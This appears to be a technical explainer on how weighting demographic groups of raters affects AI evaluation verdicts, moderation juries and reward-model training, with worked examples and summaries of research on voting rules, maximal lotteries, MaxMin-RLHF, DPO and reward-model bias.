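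A jury applies the combination rule to a small sample of people, so its verdict depends partly on who fills the seats. Suppose each group in the running example gets four of the twelve seats, and a "harmful" verdict requires seven votes. On average, 4 × (0.35 + 0.60 + 0.80) = 7 jurors will vote "harmful". If the jurors vote independently, 63% of juries will have at least seven "harmful" votes, 20% will tie at six, and 17% will have five or fewer.

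Gordon and colleagues use the median of many juries, which depends less on luck. With these seats, the median jury would almost always find the reply harmful. Their system also reports how many juries reached each verdict, so the user can see that the case was close.

How the evaluator handles ties can determine the outcome. With twelve seats, the closest match to population weights is seven for A, three for B and two for C. About 34% of juries then have at least seven "harmful" votes, 24% tie and 42% have fewer than six. If a tie counts as harmful, the reply is judged harmful, because 58% of juries have at least six "harmful" votes. If a tie counts as acceptable, the reply passes. An odd number of seats prevents ties.

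When jurors give ratings instead of votes, the median of the juries' averages can differ from a weighted mean. Suppose a reply counts as harmful if its score is above 1. Eleven jurors always rate it 0.9, and the twelfth comes from a group in which 40% rate it 4 and the rest rate it 0.9. A jury's average is 1.16 if the twelfth juror rates the reply 4, and 0.9 otherwise. Most juries average 0.9, so the median is 0.9 and the reply passes. The weighted mean, which is the average over all juries, is just above 1, so it would classify the reply as harmful.

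The median can hide a real minority within a group. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring outlying juries could encourage the ecological fallacy, which is one reason their interface shows how much the juries' verdicts vary.

### Why a group's weight isn't its influence

Now suppose every group votes as a bloc. If A and B have five seats each and C has two, any two groups together can reach the seven votes they need, but no group can alone. All three therefore have equal power, even though C has less than half as many seats as A. But if A has seven seats, B four and C one, A decides every case by itself.

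Banzhaf's index measures this kind of power by counting the winning combinations in which each group is essential, meaning that the others would lose without it. With five, five and two seats, each group is essential to two winning combinations, so each has a third of the power. With seven, four and one, only A is ever essential, so A has all the power. Under population weights, a bloc with 60% of the vote also has all the power, and C would gain no power if its share rose from 15% to 30% at B's expense.

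Real groups are usually divided, which gives small groups more chances to affect the result and gives an advantage to groups whose members agree. If two of A's four jurors vote "harmful" and two vote "acceptable", their votes cancel out, while four jurors from C who agree can decide the case.

Under a weighted mean, every change in a group's rating moves the combined rating. But a group's influence on how replies rank against one another also depends on how much its ratings vary. A group that gave every reply a 2 would have no influence on the ranking, even with 90% of the weight. In general, if the groups' ratings vary independently across replies, group g contributes w_g² σ_g² to the variance of the combined rating, where σ_g is the standard deviation of the group's mean rating from one reply to another. For example:

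| Group | Weight | Standard deviation across replies | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 37% |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 26% |
| C | 15% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 37% |

C has a quarter of A's weight but influences the ranking as much. In practice, groups' ratings tend to rise and fall together, which gives more influence to groups that agree with the others.

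### When groups use the scale differently

C's ratings might vary more because the replies affect its members more, or because its members are readier to use the ends of the scale. If the cause is only a habit of answering, the evaluator can standardise the ratings by subtracting each group's average over all replies and dividing by its standard deviation:

z_g(x) = (m_g(x) − average of m_g) / σ_g

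Standardising gives every group's ratings the same spread, so a larger weight brings more influence. But if the replies really affect C more, standardising removes the difference that the evaluator wanted to measure. It also removes any difference in average harm. If a chatbot insults C constantly and A hardly ever, both groups will have an average of zero after standardising.

Survey researchers try to separate these causes with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that everyone rates. An evaluator could ask all the groups to rate the same mild insult and the same explicit threat. If C rated both more extremely than the other groups did, the evaluator could adjust C's other ratings to correct for this. This assumes that the groups see the descriptions the same way, which is doubtful if the threat resembles one that members of C have received.

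Voting doesn't avoid the problem completely. If people in group A give a 1 only to offensive replies, while people in group C also give it to mildly annoying ones, the same share of "harmful" votes means different things in the two groups.

### Voting on ranked replies

Rankings remove differences in scale use, because a juror who doubles all her scores still puts the replies in the same order. The evaluator no longer learns how much better one reply is than another, but can use rules designed for elections. Suppose twelve jurors rank three replies, X, Y and Z:

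| Jurors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | Z | Y | X |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |

- Plurality counts only first places, so X wins with five.
- Instant runoff removes the reply with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. The three votes for Y go to Z, which then beats X by seven to five.
- Borda gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Y wins with 15, ahead of Z with 11 and X with 10.
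- Copeland's method compares the replies in pairs and picks the one with the most wins. Y beats X by seven to five and Z by eight to four.

Each of the three replies wins under at least one rule, without any change in the jury.

Freedman compared these four rules in a test of Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, the system in which personal reward models vote on a chatbot's replies. The system is meant to keep up with changing values by adding new raters over time. Since nobody can collect preferences from the future, Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each simulated rater was assigned six numbers, which set how much the rater valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the distributions of these numbers by hand, so that most 16th-century raters valued authority and purity highly and disliked equality.

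The experiment used juries of 30, drawn from one century or evenly from all three. They voted on replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman repeated each draw 200 times and reported the most frequent winner. For seven of the nine combinations of century and question, all four rules chose the same reply. With mixed juries, they agreed on only one of the three questions. The numbers in the table identify the replies:

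| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

When the rules disagreed about a mixed jury's choice, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century juries' favourite. The 16th-century jurors' rankings were the most alike, with an average correlation of at least 0.73, compared with at most 0.09 for the 20th-century jurors. The 16th-century jurors probably gave most of their first places to a single reply, which helps that reply under rules that depend on first places. So the rule gave one group an advantage even though all three had equal numbers of seats.

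Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models often write several nearly identical replies. Under plurality, these replies can split their supporters' votes and let a less popular reply win, whereas instant runoff moves the votes from one near-copy to another. The experiment can't show how often the rule would matter for real raters, since Freedman invented the raters' values and chose topics on which raters from different centuries were likely to disagree.

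### Maximal lotteries

Head-to-head comparisons don't always produce a winner. A population can prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 3 to model 1. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability instead of a rank, and sets the probabilities so that no option beats the lottery on average. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If the cycle above is evenly balanced, each model gets a third.

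*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to comparisons of language models and finds that it can be very sensitive to group weights. In its example, 80% of English speakers prefer model 1 to each of the others, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers have the cyclical preferences described above, also by 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 49% of the weight, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about a 49.5% chance each and model 2 the remaining 1%. If English speakers have 51%, model 1 beats both rivals and gets 100%.

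The researchers therefore propose robust lotteries, which do as well as possible under the worst weights in a range the evaluator sets. A range of zero gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while the widest range protects whichever group does worst.

The researchers tested the method on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare language models, and grouped the voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery with the widest range spread its probability over four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. On votes held back for testing, widening the range improved results for the worst-off group and made them slightly worse for the groups that had done best. The same happened with ethnic groups in the HUMAINE data.

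A lottery can make sense for deciding which language model answers a user's question, since different users can get different models. It is harder to defend for moderation, because two people who post the same comment could get opposite verdicts by chance.

### Leaving the disagreement in place

A chatbot's developer can also train several versions instead of merging everyone's preferences into one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one of them equals the share of raters who do:

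Σ α_j [r_j(y) > r_j(y′)] = share of raters who prefer y to y′

Here α_j is the weight of reward model r_j, and the bracket is 1 when r_j scores y higher and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply y to another reply. A single reward model has to rank one reply higher, so even if it ranks y higher, it differs from the raters by 30 percentage points. Three reward models with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% can match the raters exactly if the models weighted 50% and 20% rank y higher. They can also match an even split on another pair if the model weighted 50% ranks one reply higher and the remaining two rank it lower.

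The training data need only record what share of raters preferred each option in a pair, not who the raters were. The developer trains one reward model on these shares, trains the next on the errors that remain, and readjusts the weights after each addition. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models required depends on how much error the developer will tolerate, not on the number of raters.

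They trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human raters. Two to four models were enough to match the split among raters more closely than an ideal single model that always sides with the majority. Using more than about six models brought little further improvement.

The developer can then train a separate version of the chatbot with each reward model. The developer could show users answers from several versions, let them choose one, or pick a version at random in proportion to its weight. Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues. A comment filter must resolve the disagreement, because it can only keep or remove a comment.

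An ensemble doesn't show which groups disagree. If 30% of raters are in the minority on each of two pairs, you can't tell from the shares alone whether they are the same people both times. The developer therefore can't assume that a reward model with a weight of 15% represents group C.

An ensemble doesn't avoid the choice of group weights either, because it reproduces the implicit weights in its training data. To match the actual population, the developer would still have to record the raters' groups and weight their answers before calculating the shares.

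## Training a language model on group-weighted ratings

Most of the methods so far evaluate replies that a chatbot has already written. If a developer uses the combined rating as the reward in training, the group weights also influence what the chatbot will write.

Training usually raises the average reward while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its starting version. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), the ideal result is a chatbot that writes reply y with a probability proportional to

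π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β), where R(y) = Σ w_g r_g(y)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting version writes y, and r_g(y) is group g's reward for y, which is higher for better replies. The developer sets β, and a smaller β lets the chatbot change more.

Suppose the starting version is equally likely to answer a question with a joke or with a plain reply. Group A prefers the joke by 1 point, B has no preference, and C prefers the plain reply by 3 points:

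| Weights | Joke's advantage in combined reward | Jokes if β = 1 | Jokes if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.15 | 54% | 82% |
| Equal | −0.67 | 34% | 0.1% |

With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.15 makes the chatbot joke 82% of the time, even though an evaluator would call the two replies nearly equal. A modest change in the group weights can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

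Training can also magnify errors in the group predictions. If the model that predicts C's ratings misses a coded insult, a reply containing the insult loses no reward, so training does not discourage it.

### Which groups ordinary reward models already favour

A developer who sets no group weights still trains on a reward model that matches some groups better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open-source reward models with people's answers to questions on politics, science, personal relationships and other subjects. Elle gave each reward model a question together with each possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages:

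P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / Σ e^(score of each answer)

The alignment between a reward model and a group is 1 when these percentages match the group's answers exactly and 0 when they are as far apart as possible.

On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group, but the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across reward models. On 493 American survey questions, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67 across 60 groups. The reward models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly.

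Converting the scores into percentages makes these figures hard to interpret. If one answer scores 1 point more than the only alternative, it gets 73%. Multiplying both scores by 5 raises that to 99%, although the same answer still scores higher. A reward model whose scores are close together will therefore seem to match divided groups, whichever answers it scores highest. That might partly explain the low alignment with people at the political extremes, who may be more united.

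In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test. PRISM's participants had scored several replies to each of their own prompts, so the researchers could check how often a reward model preferred the same reply of a pair as the participant did. For each attribute, they then subtracted the agreement rate of the worst-matched group from that of the best-matched group. The table gives the range of these gaps across nine reward models:

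| Attribute | Gap in percentage points | Reward models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |

The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups tends to be larger when an attribute has many small groups, which may exaggerate the figures for religion. Differences in the topics that groups chose may also contribute to the gap. But the training data seem to affect it too, since two reward models built on the same base model with different preference data had gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points for religion.

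*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in all eight reward models it tested. The largest model's average scores for the groups had a correlation above 0.8 with those of five of the other seven. Such patterns may be common because developers use similar data and methods.

Elle tried to steer reward models towards a target group's preferences through the prompt, but this was not enough to overcome their biases. Li and colleagues instead trained reward models further with FaRM, a method that adds a term to the training objective to encourage equal treatment of responses representing different groups' perspectives. They report that it reduces the disparities. Equal treatment is also a choice of weights, and it resembles equal group weights more than population weights.

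Changing the weights given to groups of raters may not remove a reward model's bias about the people described in a prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same response before and after changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The reward model systematically gave higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male.

### Adding up the groups' rewards

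The simplest way to apply weights is to train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and use R(y) = Σ w_g r_g(y) as the reward. The developer can change the weights without retraining the reward models, but then has to train the chatbot again.

If the data are comparisons, a group's influence depends on how united it is as well as on its weight. The usual formula turns the share p of a group that prefers one reply into a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 65% of A prefer the joke, B is evenly split, and 95% of C prefer the plain reply. The gaps in favour of the joke are 0.62, 0 and −2.94. With population weights, the combined gap is

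0.60 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.15 × 2.94 ≈ −0.07

The plain reply narrowly wins, although 52% of the population prefer the joke. The formula treats group C's near-unanimity as a strong preference, but the group's members might all prefer the plain reply only slightly.

### Training for the worst-off group

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a chatbot to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest reward. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model.) Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the method. It sorts raters into groups, by their preferences if their group membership is unknown, and fits a separate reward model to each group. Training then looks for the chatbot that maximises

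the smallest value, over all groups g, of (average of r_g − β × distance from the starting version)

The method averages each group's rewards over many prompts, then finds the lowest average. A chatbot can therefore favour A on some prompts and C on others, as long as neither group does badly overall. This avoids the problem with judging every reply by its worst-off group, but it doesn't guarantee C a good reply to any particular prompt.

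The method works poorly when the worst-off group is small. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment on film reviews in which a simulated majority preferred positive reviews and a simulated minority preferred concise ones. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, the chatbot served it increasingly poorly. The minority needed about 20% of the data to get results similar to the majority's.

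This happens because each reward model learns from only one group's comparisons. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n, where n is the number of comparisons. A group with 1% of the data therefore has an error ten times as large as it would with all the data. Training can prioritize C and still serve it badly, because the reward model doesn't accurately predict C's preferences.

SharedRep-RLHF reduces this error by applying LoRe's approach to groups instead of individuals. It learns shared features from everyone's comparisons and fits only the mix of those features separately for each group. Its replies won up to 20% more often than MaxMin-RLHF's, but like LoRe, it may miss a concern that only C has.

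Another difficulty is that comparisons show only the gaps between a group's rewards, not their level. Suppose A's rewards are 2 for reply Y and 1 for reply Z, and C's are 0 for Y and 1.5 for Z. The lowest reward is 0 for Y and 1 for Z, so the worst-off rule picks Z. Adding 3 to both of C's rewards leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the new rewards fit C's comparisons equally well. But the lowest reward is then 2 for Y and 1 for Z, so the rule picks Y. Averaging the two groups' rewards picks Z in both cases.

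Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum (plus any constant) ranks replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Their theorem rules out the worst-off rule and multiplying the groups' rewards. It allows any weights, but they consider equal weight per person the natural choice and think unequal weights need a strong justification.

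Defenders of the worst-off rule can avoid the theorem by making further assumptions. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the mathematical form of the rewards so that their levels can be compared across groups. Ratings on a fixed scale also give each group a level, but comparing those levels assumes that the groups use the scale in the same way.

### Letting an algorithm adjust the weights

A third approach raises a group's weight during training if the chatbot has served it badly so far. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this in a federated system, in which each group keeps its preference data on its own computer and sends only rewards to a central server. The server gives group g the weight

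α_g = e^((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ e^((1 − h_k)/T), summed over all groups k

Here h_g measures how well the model has matched group g in the past, and T controls how strongly the weights depend on h_g. If three groups have past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the researchers' choice of T = 0.1 gives the groups weights of 4%, 11% and 84%. With T = 1, the weights would be 29%, 32% and 39%.

The server then combines the current rewards of the n groups:

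R = ln((1/n) Σ e^(α_g r_g))

This formula gives the worst-served group a share of the influence slightly larger than its weight. In the example, if current rewards equal past scores, the third group has about 89% of the influence.

However, the server uses this formula only if the groups' current rewards differ enough. It calculates a fairness index, 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. If the index is at least 0.9, the server takes a plain average. In the example the index is 0.97, so the three groups would count equally.

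The experiment treated countries as groups and used their answers to international opinion surveys. A two-billion-parameter language model was trained to predict how a typical group would answer a question, or to rank the possible answers by popularity. Separate models predicted each country's answers, and the reward measured how closely the language model's output matched those predictions.

For two of the three rewards designed for the prediction task, adaptive weights produced the same results as a plain average. The fairness index was about 0.99 in both cases, so the server probably rarely used the adaptive formula.

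Adaptive weights made more difference to the ranking task. With a reward based on how many answers were in the right position, they raised the fairness index from 0.92 to 0.95 and the average score from 0.58 to 0.61, but the worst-served country scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under a plain average. (The paper's text gives the worst-served country's score as 0.61, but its results table lists that figure as the average over countries.) With a reward based on rank correlation, adaptive weights raised the worst-served country's score from 0.40 to 0.47. The evidence that they protect the worst-served groups is therefore mixed.

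With adaptive weights, the designer chooses a rule for setting the weights instead of directly deciding that C should count for 30%. The designer still decides that badly served groups should gain influence, how to measure how well the model serves them, and how quickly the weights should change. A group could keep a large weight because its members disagree and no single answer can satisfy them all.

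### What models learned from different groups' ratings

These experiments relied heavily on simulated preferences. Ali and colleagues instead trained models on 27,375 ratings they had collected from 1,095 American and German participants. On average, about three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

The researchers made three comparisons: women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black raters. For each group, they trained separate versions of seven language models, using the same number of ratings from both groups in a comparison. The language models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and few built-in restrictions on harmful output. GPT-4o-mini, a model made by OpenAI, then scored their replies for toxicity or emotional awareness on a scale from 0 to 1:

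| Ratings used in training | Quality | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the versions trained on women's and men's ratings. The effects were also limited to the quality being rated. Those two versions did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

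Another experiment used all the toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways:

| Treatment of several ratings of one reply | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 ≈ 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping every rating also seems to create more training examples, and keeping only unanimous ratings leaves the fewest, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

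Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it, like majority voting, reduces the ratings of each reply to one label. Majority voting may have done worse because three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers. The researchers broke these ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater's answer. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

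When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, another common training method, reduced it by only 0.020. Choosing DPO over GRPO made a larger difference than using women's ratings instead of men's, and so did keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote.

The experiments show that the choice of raters can measurably change a model's behaviour, but not that a model trained on a group's ratings acquires that group's values. All the prompts concerned gender, and members of the same group often disagreed, with agreement within the six groups between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

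The results for emotional awareness are particularly hard to interpret. Black and conservative raters gave the original replies higher marks for it than White and liberal raters did, yet the models trained on Black and conservative raters' ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal raters. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 replies, but that doesn't show whose standard it used. To find out whether training on Black raters' preferences made a model better by their own standard, the researchers would have to ask Black raters to judge its replies.

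### The limits of training directly on comparisons

DPO, which Ali and colleagues used for most of their experiments, doesn't need a separate reward model. It treats β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) as the reward of reply y, where π(y) is the chatbot's current probability of writing it. Training adjusts the chatbot until the gaps between these implied rewards predict which replies raters prefer. This saves a step, but the developer has no group rewards to weight.

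Shirali and colleagues prove that comparisons without any information about the raters can't reveal which reply has the higher average reward. Suppose there are two types of rater, one making up 60% of the population and the other 40%, who choose between replies Y and Z:

| | Larger type choosing Y | Smaller type choosing Y | All raters choosing Y | Average reward gap in favour of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
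| Population 1 | 80% | 5% | 50% | −0.35 |
| Population 2 | 20% | 95% | 50% | +0.35 |

Both populations split evenly, so their comparisons look the same if nobody records who made them. Z has the higher average reward in the first population and Y in the second, but collecting more comparisons without that record would not reveal the difference.

Without this information, DPO ranks replies by their Borda count, as ordinary reward models do, and can favour a compromise that few people want. In the researchers' example, one type of user gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, a second type gives them 0, 1 and 4, and a third 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. DPO still ranks medium summaries first, because they win slightly more than half of their comparisons.

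The ranking also depends on which replies appear in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 survey questions and varied how often each answer appeared. Changing these frequencies could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136 of them, even with unlimited data.

A developer can partly correct DPO for differences between raters without knowing who they are or which groups they belong to. To do this, the developer records which pairs of comparisons came from the same person and uses them to estimate how much rewards vary between people.

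With much more information, training can in principle reach the exact answer. Suppose one rater of every type judges each pair of replies, and Δ_u is the gap between type u's rewards for Y and Z. Under the usual formula, the odds that a rater of type u picks Y are e^(Δ_u). Multiplying the odds for all types gives

P(all choose Y) / P(all choose Z) = e^(Σ Δ_u)

The sum of the gaps can therefore be calculated from the unanimous cases, and an equally weighted average requires only that sum. By the same arithmetic, a developer could double a group's weight by having two of its members judge each pair.

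This method wastes every pair on which the raters disagree. If four types are each evenly split, all four raters agree on only 12.5% of pairs, and twelve raters would agree on about 0.05%. A loss (the quantity that training minimises) is consistent if it reaches the right answer with enough data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the replies only through the chatbot's probabilities must discard the pairs on which the raters disagree.

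The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The trained model agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers never had to discard any pairs, because they redrew the simulated answers to each pair until all three types agreed, and real raters would not keep changing their answers this way.

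For practical use, Shirali and colleagues suggest going back to separate reward models. The developer trains one for each type of rater, averages their rewards, and uses the average to decide which reply in each pair counts as preferred. The developer can then train the language model on these new labels with DPO. This method uses all the comparisons and avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer must train and store several reward models and have enough data to make each one accurate. A developer who prefers unequal group weights can use them in the average and relabel the same pairs whenever the weights change.

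## Checking how much the weights matter and who answers for them

Many verdicts are the same whatever the weights are. A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest group ratings, so if every group rates a reply below 1, no weights can make the verdict harmful. Weights can change a verdict only when the group ratings fall on both sides of the cut-off, as they do in the running example. Before using a set of weights, an evaluator should find out how often this happens and how small a change in the weights would reverse each verdict.

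### The smallest change that flips a verdict

Gordon and colleagues' system can search for a counterfactual jury, which is the jury closest to the current one that would reach the opposite verdict. Suppose the current jury has eight seats for A, three for B and one for C. Its average rating is

(8 × 0.7 + 3 × 1.4 + 1 × 2.0) / 12 = 0.98

so the reply passes. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to 1.04, and the reply counts as harmful.

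To find such a change automatically, let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p′_k its number on the new jury, and s_k its predicted rating. When the current verdict is "not harmful", the software chooses p′ to minimise

Σ (p_k − p′_k)²

subject to Σ p′_k = 12 and Σ p′_k s_k / 12 > 1, where every p′_k is a whole number of at least 0. Gordon and colleagues solve this with standard optimisation software. With three groups there are only 91 possible juries, so a program could also try them all.

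The answer may not be unique. Moving a seat from A to C gives 1.09 and moving one from B to C gives 1.03, and both changes score 2, the same as moving a seat from A to B. An interface that shows only one of these changes could suggest the verdict depends on B when it depends just as much on C. The formula also treats all seats alike, so removing C's only juror counts the same as removing one of A's eight.

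The same search works for weights that aren't tied to seats. If B and C keep their relative sizes in the population, the reply is rated harmful as long as A has less than about 68% of the weight. That limit is between A's share of the country's residents (60%) and its share of the chatbot's users (75%).

### How many verdicts depend on the weights

One close case says little about a whole system. The evaluator should therefore list every set of weights that someone could defend without knowing the results, then count the verdicts that differ between any two of them. Here are five invented replies under four sets of weights from earlier examples, where "half to C" gives A 35% and B 15%:

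| Ratings by A, B and C | Residents | Users | Equal | Half to C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Never harmful |
| 0.4, 0.6, 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.88 | Never harmful |
| 0.7, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.37 | 1.45 | Depends on the weights |
| 0.5, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 1.75 | Depends on the weights |
| 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.26 | Always harmful |

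Two of the five verdicts depend on which of the listed weights are used. The second reply also has groups on both sides of the cut-off, but only a weighting outside the list would change its verdict to harmful. Compromises between the listed weights don't need testing, because a mixture of two sets always gives a rating between their two results.

This check takes little computation once the group predictions exist, since changing the weights only means repeating the final sum. An average score can't replace this check. Wu and colleagues found that different weights hardly changed their average error, but small shifts can still reverse many verdicts if ratings cluster near a cut-off.

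The result depends on which replies the evaluator tests. A random sample of real outputs gives a better estimate than a deliberately provocative dataset such as DICES. The moderators' juries changed 13.6% of verdicts relative to an ordinary classifier, but this figure doesn't measure how much the juries differed from one another.

### Disagreement between groups, within groups and in the model

A verdict can be close for reasons that have nothing to do with the weights. If s_g is the standard deviation of ratings within group g, the variance of all ratings is

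Σ w_g s_g² + Σ w_g (m_g − v)²

where m_g is the group's mean and v the combined rating. The first sum measures disagreement within groups and the second disagreement between them. With population weights and a standard deviation of 1.3 in every group, the sums are 1.69 and 0.24. Only about 12% of the variance lies between the groups, so most of the disagreement would remain even if one group had all the weight.

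Members of a targeted group are likely to disagree about reclaimed slurs, which some of them use among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes communities' attitudes to these slurs as varied and argues for going beyond a simple division between members and outsiders.

Errors in the predictions are the third possible cause. Suppose the model is typically off by 0.2 for A and B and by 0.4 for C, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the population-weighted rating is then

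√(0.60² × 0.2² + 0.25² × 0.2² + 0.15² × 0.4²) ≈ 0.14

which is twice the distance between 1.07 and the cut-off. The evaluator should collect real ratings of this reply before anyone argues about the weights.

These errors must be measured separately for each group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can stand in for human raters, using the DICES-350 conversations. Four models passed when the test drew its panels from all the raters. Only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed for Latino raters.

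Such gaps don't appear in every dataset. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* found no significant difference between groups in a language model's error rate on two datasets. On a third, the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and with 23% to 30% of other ethnic groups' labels. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no general tendency for language models to side with one demographic group, but models tended to agree with the same groups within a dataset. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a result from someone else's data, and switching models may not remove a gap.

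In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to distinguish kinds of disagreement by comparing reasons as well as verdicts. They prompted one language model to act as five moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each moderator decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification. The researchers treated similar justifications with different verdicts as a possible sign of a conflict over values. If the justifications also differed, the cause might be missing context or an ambiguous post.

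On 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, this sorting had a correlation of 0.41 with the amount of disagreement among human raters, a modest improvement over the 0.34 for a measure based only on how the five votes split. The data don't record why people disagreed, so the test can't show that the method identifies conflicts over values. Five versions of one model may also miss the same things.

### What to do when the weights decide

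**Sending the case to people.** Moderators can consider context that a model lacks, but their time is limited. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for Reddit that predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote and recommends a panel when it expects them to disagree. In simulations on a large toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending every case. On a smaller dataset, where paid raters applied a real community's rule, reaching that level meant sending 60% of cases.

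If one moderator reviews each ordinary case and three review each panel case, sending those shares of cases to panels takes 67% and 120% more reviews than using one moderator for every case. Panels also bring back implicit weights. In Venire, any member of the team can vote, so the outcome depends on who is available. An evaluator who wants C to have a particular share of the votes must reserve places for C on the panel.

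**Showing the split.** An evaluator comparing chatbots can publish each group's rating next to the combined one. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) gives moderators a model's estimate of how much raters would disagree and lets them decide which comments to review. Showing the split takes little work, but somebody still has to decide whether a comment stays up. Readers may also mistake a group's average for the opinion of all its members.

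A platform could let users or communities choose the juries that filter their own feeds. Someone in C could then hide an insult from their own feed but couldn't stop others from reading it. Many users would probably keep the default jury, so the platform would still have to choose that jury.

Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose founder invites members to try out different juries. The members agree to reserve four of the twelve seats for the group that a story concerns. The site first runs the jury privately, then uses it only to decide which comments human moderators should see first. This approach takes members' time, and a community dominated by one group could vote to give everyone else no seats.

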